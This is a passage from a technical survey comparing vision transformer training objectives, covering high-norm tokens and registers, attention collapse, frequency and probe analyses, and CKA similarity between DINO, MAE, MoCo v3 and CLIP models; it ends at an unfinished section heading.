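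This extends the 2021 observation well beyond DINO and agrees with Walmer and colleagues' finding that MAE's attention also contains object structure. The earlier contrast with supervised training also remains, since no head stands out in the supervised model. In DINOv2, DINOv3 and MAE, the heads that best separate individuals are in the last layers. In the original DINO, the selected head was in layer 7, well before the last block, from which Caron and colleagues had taken their masks.

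## High-norm tokens and registers under different objectives

DINO's attention follows objects well enough that other groups used it to build object finders that need no labels. One of them, LOST, compares the patch features of an image, starts from the patch that resembles the fewest others, and grows a region from there. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) noticed that LOST did about as badly with DINOv2 as with a supervised network, although DINOv2's features are excellent for other dense tasks. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* traces the failure to a few patch tokens whose vectors are roughly ten times as long as the others.

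### What the long vectors contain

A vector's norm is its length. In DINOv2's largest model, the 40-block ViT-g/14, most patch tokens have an output norm below 100, while 2.37% exceed 150. Darcet and colleagues picked the 150 cutoff by hand because the norms fall into two separate groups, and they warn that other models need other cutoffs. The high-norm tokens stand out from about layer 15 onwards. They appear only after the first third of training, and of six DINOv2 sizes from Tiny to giant, only the three largest (Large, Huge and giant) have them.

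Most of these tokens come from plain background. Darcet and colleagues compared each patch with its four neighbours before the first attention layer, and found that the patches that later became high-norm tokens were nearly identical to their neighbours. These tokens also lie towards the edge of the frame, away from where the subject usually is.

To find out what such a token contains, the same group trained linear probes on single tokens. The last three rows of the table give the probes' accuracy at classifying the whole image from one token.

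| Probe on DINOv2 ViT-g/14 | Ordinary patch token | High-norm token | CLS token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own position in the grid (%) | 41.7 | 22.8 | |
| Error in reconstructing own pixels | 18.4 | 25.2 | |
| ImageNet class (%) | 65.8 | 69.0 | 86.0 |
| Type of aircraft (%) | 17.1 | 79.1 | 87.3 |
| Type of car (%) | 10.8 | 85.2 | 91.5 |

A classifier can thus identify an aircraft from a token that started out as a piece of sky almost as well as from the CLS token. The advantage on ImageNet is only three points here, but when Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026), they measured 68.3% against 50.0%.

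Darcet and colleagues conclude that a large network trained for long enough learns which patches are redundant and reuses their tokens to store and process information about the whole image.

### Which objectives produce them

| Objective | Models examined | High-norm patch tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Class labels | DeiT III, Small and larger | yes |
| Image-text contrastive | OpenCLIP, Base and larger; OpenAI's CLIP, Large | yes |
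| Self-distillation | DINO, Small and Base | no |
| Self-distillation and masked patches | DINOv2, Small to giant | only from Large upwards |
| Masked pixels | MAE, Large | none found |
| Other objectives | MoCo v3, BEiT, iBOT | not tested in these studies |

Darcet and colleagues found high-norm tokens in the Base and Large models of both OpenCLIP and DeiT III, a 2022 recipe for supervised training, but none in DINO. Baxevanakis and colleagues also found them in DeiT III Small. They measured higher norms in OpenCLIP's Base model than in its Huge model, so size alone doesn't determine the norms.

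The MAE entry comes from Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), who examined ViTs in a section of *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. They looked for single coordinates much larger than all the others, which give high-norm tokens their large norms. In the CLIP and DINOv2 ViT-L models, each image produced fewer than four such values, all in a few patch tokens. In MAE's ViT-L, one coordinate was similarly large in every token, so no token stood out.

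Neither plain self-distillation (DINO) nor masked autoencoding produces high-norm tokens in these comparisons, but for DINO the reason may be model size rather than the objective. The DINO models compared are Small or Base, and DINOv2 doesn't have high-norm tokens at those sizes either. Training a DINO ViT-L for a long time would show whether the objective prevents them.

The case for MAE is somewhat better, since CLIP and DINOv2 do have high-norm tokens at the same model size. MAE saw far fewer images than either, but that is probably not the whole explanation, because *Training Vision Transformers to Focus* shows stray attention peaks in a DeiT III ViT-L trained only on ImageNet-1K, the same images that MAE used. MAE's dummy token could also serve as spare memory from the start, and the entry rests on only one model.

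Baxevanakis and colleagues point out that stray attention and high norms are not quite the same thing. In DINOv2's ViT-L, they found patches that drew heavy CLS attention but had ordinary norms at the output, and concluded that these were not high-norm tokens. A simpler explanation may be that the patches had high norms in earlier layers, which a measurement at the output would miss. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) tracked the same architecture layer by layer and found that the norms rise sharply at layer 17 and drop again in the last layer.

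The training objective also affects the gap in position information between high-norm and ordinary tokens. Baxevanakis and colleagues ran the probes on several models, counting the 2% of tokens with the largest norms in each as outliers. In DINOv2's giant model, a probe correctly predicted the position of 45.5% of ordinary tokens and 7.6% of outliers. The figures were 7.5% and 7.1% in DeiT III Medium, and 6.8% and 8.2% in OpenCLIP Base. Supervised and image-text training had left little position information in any patch token. Baxevanakis and colleagues credit the masked-patch loss for the position information in DINOv2's ordinary tokens.

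The other two findings hold in all three models. The error in reconstructing a patch's pixels was 1.7 to 2.7 times as large for outliers as for other tokens. Class predictions from outliers were also more accurate, by about ten percentage points in DeiT III Medium and OpenCLIP Base and by 18 in DINOv2's giant model. DINOv2 Small served as a control, because the top 2% of its tokens by norm are not a separate group. The difference in class accuracy in this control was 1.4 points.

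### Registers during training and at test time

Darcet and colleagues give the network spare tokens, which they call registers. They add a few learned vectors to the input sequence, like additional CLS tokens, and discard their outputs. To test the idea, they trained three pairs of models, with and without registers: DeiT III ViT-B and DINOv2 ViT-L on ImageNet-22K, and OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 on licensed images with captions. Within each pair the objective and the data are the same, which is rare in comparisons of ViTs.

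In all three pairs, the high-norm patch tokens disappeared. In DINOv2, the registers had the large norms instead. In a model with one register, classifying aircraft from that register gave 71.1% accuracy, close to the 73.3% from the high-norm patches it replaced. One register is enough to clean up the attention maps. Darcet and colleagues used four, which add less than 2% to the computation.

Jiang and colleagues get a similar result without retraining. They first looked for the component that produces the high-norm tokens. In OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16, the norms jump after the MLP of layer 6, and the CLS token attends strongly to the same patches immediately afterward. Fewer than ten hidden units of that MLP are responsible, and the same ones are active on all outlier patches in all images. DINOv2's ViT-L/14 has a comparable set of fewer than 25 at layer 17. The method finds these "register neurons"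 automatically by averaging each neuron's activation over the outlier positions and keeping the neurons with the highest averages.

For each register neuron, the edit copies the highest activation in the image to a chosen token and sets the neuron to zero everywhere else. The high-norm vector then forms at the chosen token, and the CLS attention goes there too. Jiang and colleagues used this edit to arrange the outliers in the shape of a heart. The same edit to random neurons did not move the outliers, even with equally high values. A test-time register is an extra token, filled with zeros and used as the edit's target, so the outliers form there instead of in the image tokens.

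The network needs a high-norm vector somewhere. When Jiang and colleagues set the register neurons to zero without moving the vector elsewhere, OpenCLIP's zero-shot performance on ImageNet fell by about 20%. Editing the neurons to move the outliers also gives causal evidence that a high norm erases a token's information about its patch. CLIP often misclassifies an object with a different word written on it. These attacks succeeded against OpenAI's CLIP in 50.5% of cases, and in 7.5% after the edit moved the outliers onto the writing. Blanking out the writing in the image reduced the rate to 7.6%.

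The next table compares the models before and after each remedy. The rows for trained registers come from Darcet and colleagues, and those for test-time registers come from Jiang and colleagues. Object discovery is LOST's success rate on the PASCAL VOC 2007 photographs, where the original DINO reaches 61.9.

| Model | Registers | ImageNet linear probe (%) | Object discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT III | trained | 84.7 → 84.7 | 11.7 → 27.1 |
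| OpenCLIP | trained | 78.2 → 78.1 | 38.8 → 37.1 |
| DINOv2 | trained | 84.3 → 84.8 | 35.3 → 55.4 |
| OpenCLIP | test-time | 77.4 → 77.5 | 30.8 → 30.9 |
| DINOv2 | test-time | 86.3 → 86.3 | 32.2 → 53.8 |

Adding registers barely changes classification under any objective. It greatly improves object discovery for DeiT III and DINOv2, but not for OpenCLIP. Darcet and colleagues suggest this is because they ran LOST on OpenCLIP's attention values, and its value matrix seems to map the high-norm vectors to almost nothing, so the outliers were already missing from LOST's input. Nobody in these studies has tried test-time registers on a supervised ViT.

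I would be careful with the small accuracy gains.

Baxevanakis and colleagues compared the released DINOv2 models with and without registers and found that the versions with registers scored higher, by 0.5 points for Small, 0.4 for Base, 0.7 for Large and 0.4 for giant. Small and Base had no high-norm tokens to begin with, so removing them can't explain the gain at those sizes. The two versions also come from separate training runs, as Jiang and colleagues note, and results vary a little between runs anyway.

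### Do registers improve attention maps?

The maps look cleaner, but the segmentation scores are less clear. *Training Vision Transformers to Focus* averages the last layer's CLS attention over all heads, keeps the patches above the mean, and compares the resulting mask with hand-drawn outlines. The overlap (IoU) on ImageNet photographs was 38.2 for DeiT III, 47.1 for OpenAI's CLIP, 52.4 for DINOv2 and 53.7 for DINOv2 with registers. The order was the same on PASCAL VOC. All four are ViT-L models, but they differ in training data, and DeiT III uses 16-pixel patches while the others use 14-pixel ones, so the ranking doesn't isolate the effect of the objective. In the example images, the DeiT III and CLIP maps are full of stray patches, but DINOv2 has only one, which left little for registers to correct.

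Jiang and colleagues tested the released DINOv2 ViT-L/14 on the same photographs and got the opposite result, with an IoU of 38.3 without trained registers and 33.9 with them. The share of correctly labelled pixels rose with registers in their test, from 87.6% to 91.4%, but fell in the other one, from 76.1% to 74.0%. The two groups turn maps into masks differently, which probably matters more here than the registers do. Test-time registers raised IoU from 34.7 to 40.0 in OpenCLIP and from 38.3 to 38.9 in DINOv2.

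The effect was larger in models that the first group trained from scratch on ImageNet-1K with the DINOv2 losses. Their ViT-L/16 scored 51.9 without registers and 63.7 with four. These scores come from separate experiments that the paper does not compare directly, but the objective, data and patch size match.

Registers do not always prevent stray attention, either. When the same group added a loss that directs attention away from a chosen box, a strong peak appeared in the top-left patch of the averaged maps, despite the four registers, and object discovery on VOC 2007 fell from 58.6 to 42.0. The peak did not appear when they combined this loss with a second one that directs attention into the box. The loss can therefore affect whether stray attention appears, even with the same architecture and images.

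### Memory or constant bias

The probes show that high-norm tokens contain information about the whole image. Sun and colleagues tested whether the network uses this information in DINOv2 models with registers. At every layer, they replaced each register's vector with its average over 10,000 images, so that the registers could no longer carry information about the specific image being processed. ImageNet accuracy stayed practically the same for all four model sizes (86.3% and 86.2% for Large, 87.0% both times for giant).

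Sun and colleagues altered the two largest activations at layer 13 of CLIP's ViT-L, which has no registers. Setting them to zero lowered accuracy considerably, but setting them to their usual values made almost no difference. They conclude that the tokens act as a constant bias in attention.

A constant can be useful because the attention weights of each token have to add up to 1, so a head cannot attend to nothing. Let $R$ be the set of high-norm tokens or registers. The output of a head at token $i$ splits into two sums:

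$$o_i = \sum_{j\in R} A_{ij}\,v_j + \sum_{j\notin R} A_{ij}\,v_j .$$

If the values $v_j$ in $R$ are the same for every image, the first sum is a fixed vector scaled by the attention that goes to $R$. As that attention increases, the second sum, which carries the content, shrinks. Attending mostly to $R$ can therefore nearly turn off a head that has nothing useful to add. The effect is strongest if the values in $R$ are close to zero, as they seem to be in OpenCLIP. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) lists this "no-op" account among the main explanations of attention sinks in both ViTs and language models.

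In *SINDER*, Wang, Zhang and Salzmann (2024) dispute that the high-norm tokens hold global information at all. In DINOv2, these tokens point in nearly the same direction. The paper attributes this to the weights, arguing that repeated multiplication by similar matrices stretches a vector towards one dominant direction, whatever it contained at first. Limiting the largest singular values of the weight matrices (the factors by which the matrices stretch vectors) reduced the high norms.

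But nearly parallel vectors can differ in ways that a probe can detect. Suppose each token is the sum of a fixed part of length 500 and an image-dependent part of length 50. Two such tokens from different images would be only about 8 degrees apart even if their image-dependent parts were unrelated, and a linear classifier could use just those parts. This would explain how the tokens can have high probe scores even though their direction is nearly constant.

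On current evidence, the bias account better explains what the tokens do for classification, while the memory account describes information that can be read from the tokens but is apparently not needed. However, Sun and colleagues report classification results for the fixed registers, not segmentation or depth. In CLIP, they fixed only two of the token's 1,024 coordinates, so the others could still carry information.

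These tokens may also become unnecessary before the last layer. *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025) replaced them with nearby ordinary tokens in the final layers of CLIP's ViT-L/14, and the share of COCO captions for which the right image ranked first rose from 35.3% to 37.5%. Results are mixed for vision-language models, which feed a ViT's patch tokens to a language model. *To Sink or Not to Sink* (2025) finds that the ViT's high-attention tokens carry coarse context and strongly affect the output. But when Jiang and colleagues moved one such model's outliers into a register that the language model did not receive, the full model's average score on eight benchmarks stayed at 46.2.

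Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, attribute more of the problem to the objective. They argue that when the target describes the whole image only coarsely and attention reaches every patch, the network can use background patches as a shortcut to the global meaning. They call this lazy aggregation, and they report better results on 12 benchmarks from a method that selects which patch features enter the CLS token. The account fits supervised models and CLIP, as well as MAE, which has no image-level target. It fits DINO less well, because DINO's only target describes the whole image, yet it has no high-norm tokens. DINOv2 is also hard to explain this way, because its patch tokens have their own targets, yet the large versions still develop outliers.

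### Are the sparse repeating patterns the same thing?

The patterns that Walmer and colleagues found in the supervised ViT-B/16 and in CLIP closely resemble high-norm tokens. Label and caption training produce high-norm tokens at Base size, while DINO does not. In OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16, these tokens form at layer 6 of 12, about where the patterns begin. Both the patterns and the high-norm tokens also recur at some of the same positions across images. In DINOv2, more than 20% of the tokens at certain positions have a high norm, although Darcet and colleagues trace part of that unevenness to how the original code resized position embeddings.

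No source here tests the link directly. Walmer and colleagues did not measure norms, and neither Darcet and colleagues nor Jiang and colleagues cite their paper. The closest thing to a test is the edit to OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16, a model with the same architecture and objective as Walmer's CLIP model but different weights. After the edit moved the outliers to a test-time register, the CLS attention maps no longer showed the stray peaks. There is no such experiment for supervised ViTs.

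Walmer and colleagues' guess that these layers compute the final decision is compatible with the newer account. In CLIP's ViT-L/14, *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* found less class information in the CLS token than in ordinary patch tokens through the middle layers, and more in the final ones, so the late layers assemble the image-level answer. But when Jiang and colleagues moved the peaks out of the image, OpenCLIP's zero-shot accuracy stayed at 71.3%, so the peaks don't mark the patches that the answer depends on.

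## Contrastive and masked training compared on the same images

Two studies control for training data by comparing ViT-B/16 models that were all trained on ImageNet-1K without labels. *What Do Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Learn?* (Park, Kim et al., 2023) mainly compares MoCo v3 with SimMIM, and *Objectives Matter* (Shekhar, Bordes et al., 2023) compares MoCo v3 and DINO with MAE.

The recipes still differ in training length and augmentation. Shekhar and colleagues list 800 passes through ImageNet for MAE and 300 each for MoCo v3 and DINO. Adjusted for how much of each image the encoder processes per pass, this equals 200 complete passes for MAE and 600 for MoCo v3. MAE's recipe only crops the images, while those of MoCo v3 and DINO also flip them, change their colours and blur them. Some apparent effects of contrastive training may therefore come from these augmentations.

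Park and colleagues wanted to explain why contrastive and masked models did well in different settings. In published results, contrastive models did better with linear probes on frozen features and at small model sizes, while masked models did better after fine-tuning, at large model sizes and at object detection.

### Attention collapse

On ImageNet's validation images, attention reached much further on average in MoCo v3 than in SimMIM, especially in the later layers. This agrees with what Walmer and colleagues found for MoCo v3 and MAE. The average doesn't show whether different patches attend to different places, so Park and colleagues also displayed the attention maps of two patches in different parts of an image. In MoCo v3's late layers, the two maps were almost identical, and both followed the outline of the object. In SimMIM, each patch attended mainly to its own surroundings and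 to patches that resembled it.

Park and colleagues use the term "attention collapse" for the uniformity in MoCo v3. This is different from the collapse that DINO's centring and sharpening prevent.

To measure it, they treat attention as a probability distribution. Pick a query patch $q$ at random from the $N$ patches, so that $p(q)=1/N$, and then pick a key patch $k$ with a probability equal to the attention weight $A_{qk}$. The joint probability is $p(q,k)=A_{qk}/N$. If attention depends on the query, knowing $q$ helps to predict $k$. The mutual information $I$ measures how much it helps, and dividing by the entropies $H$ (the uncertainty about each variable alone) gives a score from 0 to 1, the normalised mutual information:

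$$\mathrm{NMI} = \frac{I(q,k)}{\sqrt{H(q)\,H(k)}}, \qquad I(q,k) = H(k) - H(k\mid q).$$

In an image of four tokens, if all four queries share the same attention pattern, whatever it is, then knowing the query gives no information about the key, so $I=0$ and the score is 0. If every token attends only to itself, the query determines the key, so all three quantities equal $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits and the score is 1.

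Now let each token give 0.7 of its attention to itself and 0.1 to each of the other three. Every token still receives a quarter of all attention, so $H(q)=H(k)=2$ bits. The uncertainty that remains once the query is known is

$$H(k\mid q) = -0.7\log_2 0.7 - 3\times 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 1.36 \text{ bits},$$

which leaves $I\approx 0.64$ bits and a score of $0.64/2\approx 0.32$. A fairly local head can thus score well below one half. The score also depends on the number of tokens. With 196 tokens, 0.7 on oneself and the remaining 0.3 spread evenly over the others gives about 0.58, so values from models with different patch sizes are hard to compare.

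In the later layers, MoCo v3 scored far below SimMIM. DINO behaved like MoCo v3, and BEiT and MAE behaved like SimMIM. The same difference appeared in ViT-Tiny and ViT-Small.

MoCo v3's third layer is an exception because a few of its heads score close to 1 and raise the layer's average. Park and colleagues describe this layer as local. A score near 1 means only that each patch has its own target, which could be the patch itself or the one beside it. Some of these heads may therefore be the offset heads that Walmer and colleagues found in MoCo v3's early layers.

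A score near 0 is ambiguous as well. Attention scores 0 when every query attends to the same object, but also when it is spread evenly over the image or always goes to one stray high-norm token. The evidence linking collapse to objects comes from the attention maps, not the score.

In *UNIP*, Zhang, Wen and colleagues (2025) repeated the measurement on more models, all plain ViTs pretrained on ImageNet. The score for DINO's ViT-S came close to 0 in the last layers. iBOT, which adds a masked-patch loss to DINO's, collapsed less. In MAE's ViT-L the score fell towards the middle of the network and rose again at the end. DeiT and DeiT III, which learn from class labels, also had late layers in which all patches attended to the same foreground regions.

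Zhang and colleagues attribute the collapse to setting a target for the whole image, as both labels and two-view agreement do. On this explanation, the collapse is not specific to contrastive training, although later theoretical work offers a proof for the contrastive case. The local attention of masked models also has more than one possible cause, since patches may attend to their neighbours because of position rather than content.

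### What collapse does to the patch tokens

If every patch gathers the same information in the same proportions, the attention step adds the same vector $c$ to every token. The differences between tokens then stay as they were:

$$(z_i + c) - (z_j + c) = z_i - z_j .$$

Park and colleagues found nearly this pattern when they plotted the 196 tokens of one image before and after attention in MoCo v3's last layer. All the tokens shifted together. In SimMIM's first layer, attention moved the tokens in different directions and spread them out.

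They then measured the spread with singular values, which describe how far a set of vectors extends along successive independent directions. Most of MoCo v3's layers hardly increased the spread of tokens within an image, and some decreased it. All but the last few of SimMIM's layers increased it. When each image was represented by the average of its tokens, MoCo v3 increased the spread between images, while SimMIM hardly did. In a two-dimensional plot of 3,528 tokens from 18 images, MoCo v3's final tokens formed a compact cluster for each image, while SimMIM's tokens from different images were mixed together.

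The heads in MoCo v3's late layers also produced outputs more similar to one another than SimMIM's did. Moving from ViT-Small to ViT-Base, which doubles the number of heads, made SimMIM's heads more diverse but hardly changed MoCo v3's. Park and colleagues infer that contrastive training wastes capacity in large models. However, they trained their Small and Large models for only 100 epochs, and memory limits forced them to use a quarter of the batch size for the Large ones. The smaller batch could hurt a contrastive loss in particular.

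Park and colleagues tested the effect of attention range directly by restricting MoCo v3's attention to a window around each patch. As the window shrank, linear-probe accuracy fell and accuracy after fine-tuning rose, which made the model more like a masked one. This is the study's best evidence that the range of attention itself contributes to the difference in accuracy between contrastive and masked models.

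Their further claim, that contrastive models are unsuitable for dense prediction (tasks that need an output for each location), has less support. In their own appendix, MoCo v3 scored 39.7 and SimMIM 35.4 on the ADE20K segmentation dataset. In Walmer and colleagues' tests, frozen MoCo v3 and DINO models tracked objects through video better than MAE did. The equation above suggests why. Uniform attention adds no differences between tokens, but it doesn't remove existing ones, and the MLPs still process each token separately.

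Shekhar and colleagues tested detection on COCO, first with the ViT frozen and then with the whole system fine-tuned. The scores below are average precision for all objects, small objects and large objects. "Multi-crop" is DINO's use of small local views.

| Model | Frozen, all | Frozen, small | Frozen, large | Fine-tuned, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 30.25 | 18.69 | 39.93 | 51.57 |
| MoCo v3 | 28.75 | 15.49 | 40.21 | 48.81 |
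| DINO | 32.57 | 19.89 | 44.14 | 47.73 |
| DINO without multi-crop | 29.97 | 17.55 | 40.82 | not reported |

MAE did better than MoCo v3 on small objects, as expected if its features are more local. But the full DINO recipe was best in all three frozen evaluations, and removing multi-crop lowered its score by 2.6 points, more than the gap between MAE and MoCo v3. So the choice of views can matter more than the choice between these two objectives. After fine-tuning, MAE was clearly ahead.

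Zhang and colleagues' results on infrared images suggest that model size also matters. After fine-tuning for segmentation, iBOT scored 62.09% and MAE 55.39% with ViT-S, but with ViT-L the gap nearly closed, at 64.97% and 64.35%. The researchers argue that segmentation benefits most from layers whose patches attend both to their neighbours and to the main object. In MAE, such layers became prominent only in the large model.

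### Frequencies, textures and shapes

Because contrastive training compares whole images, Park and colleagues expected it to favour broad structure and masked training to favour fine detail. They applied a Fourier transform to the grid of token vectors in each layer to separate slow variation across the image (low frequencies) from rapid variation (high frequencies). High frequencies were much weaker in MoCo v3 than in SimMIM.

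Spatial frequency across tokens is an uncertain guide to whether a network encodes shape or texture, although Park and colleagues equate low frequencies with shapes and high frequencies with textures. On a 14 by 14 grid of patches, the highest frequency is an alternation between neighbouring patches, or one cycle every 32 pixels. Fur and fabric vary within a single patch, and a network can encode their texture in the 768 numbers of one token. It could give every token in a lawn the same "grass" vector, which would produce no high frequencies. The finding that MoCo v3 has weak high frequencies is close to a restatement of the finding that its tokens within an image resemble each other.

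Two tests of behaviour are more direct. The first used Stylized ImageNet, which contains photographs with altered textures but recognisable shapes. Compared with a supervised ViT, a linear classifier on MoCo v3's features relied more on shape, and one on SimMIM's features relied more on texture. In the second, Park and colleagues added random noise within a narrow band of frequencies. High-frequency noise lowered SimMIM's accuracy much more than MoCo v3's. Fine-tuning reduced both differences but did not eliminate them.

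These tests show that the two trained models differ, but the contrastive loss may not cause all of the difference. Some of it may come from the blur and colour changes applied to MoCo v3's training images. Blurring removes fine detail from some views, so the loss directly penalises reliance on that detail. The colour changes have a similar effect on colour and texture. Separating the two explanations would require training MoCo v3 without blur and colour changes, which would probably lower its accuracy.

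In a later paper, *Beyond Compression*, Kitessa and Zhao (2026) studied frequencies in other models, using a different measure. They tested whether the amount of fine or coarse detail in an image can be predicted from a frozen vector. They converted each image to greyscale, divided its Fourier energy into 12 bands and trained a linear regression to predict the share of energy in each band. The score is the correlation between predicted and true shares on held-out images, averaged over the bands. The table gives their results for ImageNet photographs.

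| Stage | CLIP ViT-L/14 | CLIP ViT-B/32 | DINOv2 ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch embeddings, averaged | 0.331 | 0.260 | 0.375 |
| Middle of the network | 0.714 | 0.761 | 0.754 |
| Last block | 0.520 | 0.568 | 0.595 |
| Output | 0.518 | 0.562 | 0.508 |

In all three models, the information in every band, including the finest, was easiest to read halfway through. From there to the last block, it became harder to read by about the same amount in each band. At least by this measure, CLIP's contrastive training doesn't appear to remove fine detail selectively.

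Park and colleagues' result can still be correct. MoCo v3's training blurs images, which encourages the model to ignore fine detail, and CLIP's training does not. Kitessa and Zhao also didn't include a masked autoencoder. Finally, a vector can contain an image's overall share of fine detail without recording where that detail is.

The drop of 0.087 at DINOv2's output is a difference between two kinds of token, because Kitessa and Zhao read the earlier stages from the average of the patch tokens and the output from the CLS token. The same comparison is missing for CLIP, where they used the CLS token from the middle of the network onwards. DINOv2's drop was largest at low to middle frequencies, which doesn't fit the idea that an image-level token mainly keeps coarse structure.

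### Where the class information sits

Park and colleagues trained a linear probe on every layer. SimMIM's early layers separated ImageNet classes better than MoCo v3's, but its last layers separated them worse. MoCo v3's probe accuracy rose with depth, while SimMIM's fell in the last layers. SimMIM's best layer was less accurate than MoCo v3's best layer.

SimMIM has only a linear layer after the ViT, so its last blocks have to turn their representation back into pixels. This could also explain why its tokens become less spread out near the end. Walmer and colleagues found that in BEiT, which also lacks a separate decoder, the late layers resemble the early layers more than they resemble the middle ones.

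MAE offers a test because its decoder is a separate transformer. Park and colleagues ran the encoder and decoder together without hiding any patches. In the later encoder layers, attention depended less on the query than in SimMIM. In the decoder it depended on the query more, as expected if the decoder fills gaps from nearby patches. SimMIM's last four layers weakened high frequencies, whereas MAE's late encoder layers, apart from the last, did not. MAE's decoder seems to do work that SimMIM's last blocks have to do. Kaiming He and colleagues had already reached the same conclusion because deeper decoders gave higher probe accuracy. The test is limited because MAE's encoder processed only 49 patches at a time in training but was given all 196 here.

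Some non-masked models also have late layers that specialise in the training task. *ViT-Split* (2025) divides the layers of DINOv2, MAE and several other models into an early and a late group by the similarity of their features, and describes the late group as a decoder for the training task. In DINOv2, the early layers are more alike across model sizes than the late ones.

Shekhar and colleagues asked whether class information is missing from MAE's final CLS token or only hard to extract. They trained linear probes on the final CLS token alone, on that token plus the one from the most helpful earlier block, and on the CLS tokens of all blocks. The figures are ImageNet accuracy in per cent, averaged over the best five runs of a search over training settings.

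| CLS tokens given to the probe | MoCo v3 | DINO | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last block | 76.33 | 77.78 | 67.73 |
| Last block and best earlier block | 76.61 | 77.97 | 69.53 |
| All blocks | 75.77 | 77.24 | 70.12 |

MAE gained 2.4 points when the probe used all blocks, while MoCo v3 and DINO lost about half a point. Giving the probe a second copy of the final token brought no such improvement, so the larger input alone did not explain MAE's gain. A three-layer nonlinear probe on the final token alone raised MAE's accuracy by 1.33 points. MoCo v3 and DINO gained less than half a point from a two-layer probe and nothing more from deeper ones.

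MAE spreads some class information across its layers and stores some in a form that a linear probe can't use, but this explains only part of the gap. Even a probe on all of MAE's blocks scored more than six points below a probe on MoCo v3's last block alone. The experiment also left out the patch tokens, which carry all of MAE's training signal.

### Flips

The representations differ partly in what they leave out. To show this, Shekhar and colleagues trained a diffusion model, a generator that turns random noise into images, to reproduce ImageNet photographs from a ViT's final CLS vector. They then generated several images from the same vector with different noise. Anything that stays the same across the images must come from the vector, and anything that varies is probably missing from it.

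The generated objects faced left in some images and right in others when the vectors came from MoCo v3 and DINO, but always faced the same way as in the original photograph when the vectors came from MAE. Ignoring left and right helps classification, since an animal belongs to the same class whichever way it faces.

Invariance to flips comes from the two-view loss and the choice of views together. According to the training tables, MoCo v3 and DINO used random flips and MAE did not. Adding flips would probably not make MAE invariant, because its input and target would be flipped together. But MoCo v3 and DINO might well have kept the direction if their recipes had left out flips.

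### How similar is MAE to the joint-embedding models?

Probes test for particular information. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two representations as a whole. Pass the same $n$ images through both networks and collect the vectors in two matrices $X$ and $Y$, with one row per image and the mean of each column subtracted. Linear CKA, as *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (2026) defines it, is

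$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert X^{\top}Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\;\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of all squared entries of a matrix. An equivalent way to compute it is to make a table of the similarities between all pairs of images for each network and take the cosine similarity of the two tables. The score is 1 if both networks arrange the images in the same way, even if one arrangement is a rotated or enlarged copy of the other. The vectors may have different lengths.

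Shekhar and colleagues found that MoCo v3 and DINO were very similar to each other through the early and middle layers, while MAE was very different from both. The first quarter of MAE's layers corresponded to the first half of the other models' layers, and the rest of MAE's layers corresponded to the second half. MAE differed mainly in its attention and normalisation layers. MoCo v3's early and middle attention layers resembled none of MAE's, but the two models' fully connected layers were more alike.

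MAE looks much less exceptional in Walmer and colleagues' comparison of final layers. Its patch tokens were highly similar to those of DINO and MoCo v3, and less similar to those of BEiT, the other masked model. Its CLS token was about as similar to those of DINO and MoCo v3 as to that of BEiT. The patch tokens were also highly similar in other sizes of the self-supervised models.

| | Shekhar and colleagues | Walmer and colleagues |
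|---|---|---|
| Layers | all types of layer, throughout the network | output of the last block |
| Tokens | not specified | CLS and patch tokens separately |
| Images | 1,024, in batches of 32 | 5,000, from 50 ImageNet classes |
| Models | released models, checked against retrained copies | released models |

The number of images is an unlikely explanation. Both groups use the same estimator, which corrects for batch size, and Shekhar and colleagues found no noticeable change with up to a million images or batches of up to 1,024. The restriction to 50 classes could matter more. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) compared 64 vision models on 23 datasets and found that the similarity of a pair of models can change considerably depending on the images, especially for pairs that are neither very similar nor very different. But it cites earlier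 work in which using a subset of the data changed the scores but not the ranking of the pairs.

The choice of layers is a better candidate. An attention layer's queries, keys and values are intermediate results, whereas a block's output includes everything that the patch embedding and earlier blocks have added to the residual stream. Two networks could compute very different attention and still have similar block outputs. *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* warns that residual connections can raise CKA between layers of one ViT, and they may do the same between two ViTs that start from the same pixels.

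The choice of tokens could also affect the score. If the comparison keeps all 196 patch tokens in their places, two images count as similar when they have similar content in the same positions. Any network that preserves the layout of light and dark areas would then score fairly high, but a comparison of CLS tokens lacks this shared source of similarity.

The two studies also disagree about MoCo v3 and DINO. Shekhar and colleagues found these models dissimilar in the last three blocks, while Walmer and colleagues found them more alike than any other pair in the last layer. A difference in measurement, rather than anything particular to MAE, probably explains why one study got higher scores at the end of the network than the other. Computing CKA separately for the CLS token and the patch tokens, at every block and on the same images, would probably settle the disagreement.

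A high CKA score would still not mean that the models contain the same information. *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* points out that two layers with high CKA can encode different features. *Do Foundation Models Know Geometry?* (2026) tested eight vision models on photographs of hands. Across all 28 pairs, CKA had practically no correlation (0.03) with the difference in how well linear probes predicted geometric measurements. CLIP and SigLIP 2 had the lowest CKA, at 0.412, but their probes were equally accurate, while the probes for DINOv2 and DINOv3 differed in accuracy despite a CKA of 0.881. Similarly, MAE's patch tokens were far worse than DINO's at identifying objects in Walmer and colleagues' clustering test, even though the two models had high CKA.

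Shekhar and colleagues' broader claim, that the objective shapes the representation more than the architecture does, has better support. Convolutional ResNet-50 networks trained with joint-embedding objectives resembled joint-embedding ViTs more than MAE did. Masked Siamese Networks (MSN) hide patches as MAE does, but they train for agreement between views instead of reconstruction. Their features were close to those of DINO and MoCo v3, so reconstruction seems to matter more than masking. In the comparison of 64 models, the objective also separated groups of similar models better than architecture or size did, although these properties are correlated across released models.

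### What fine-tuning changes

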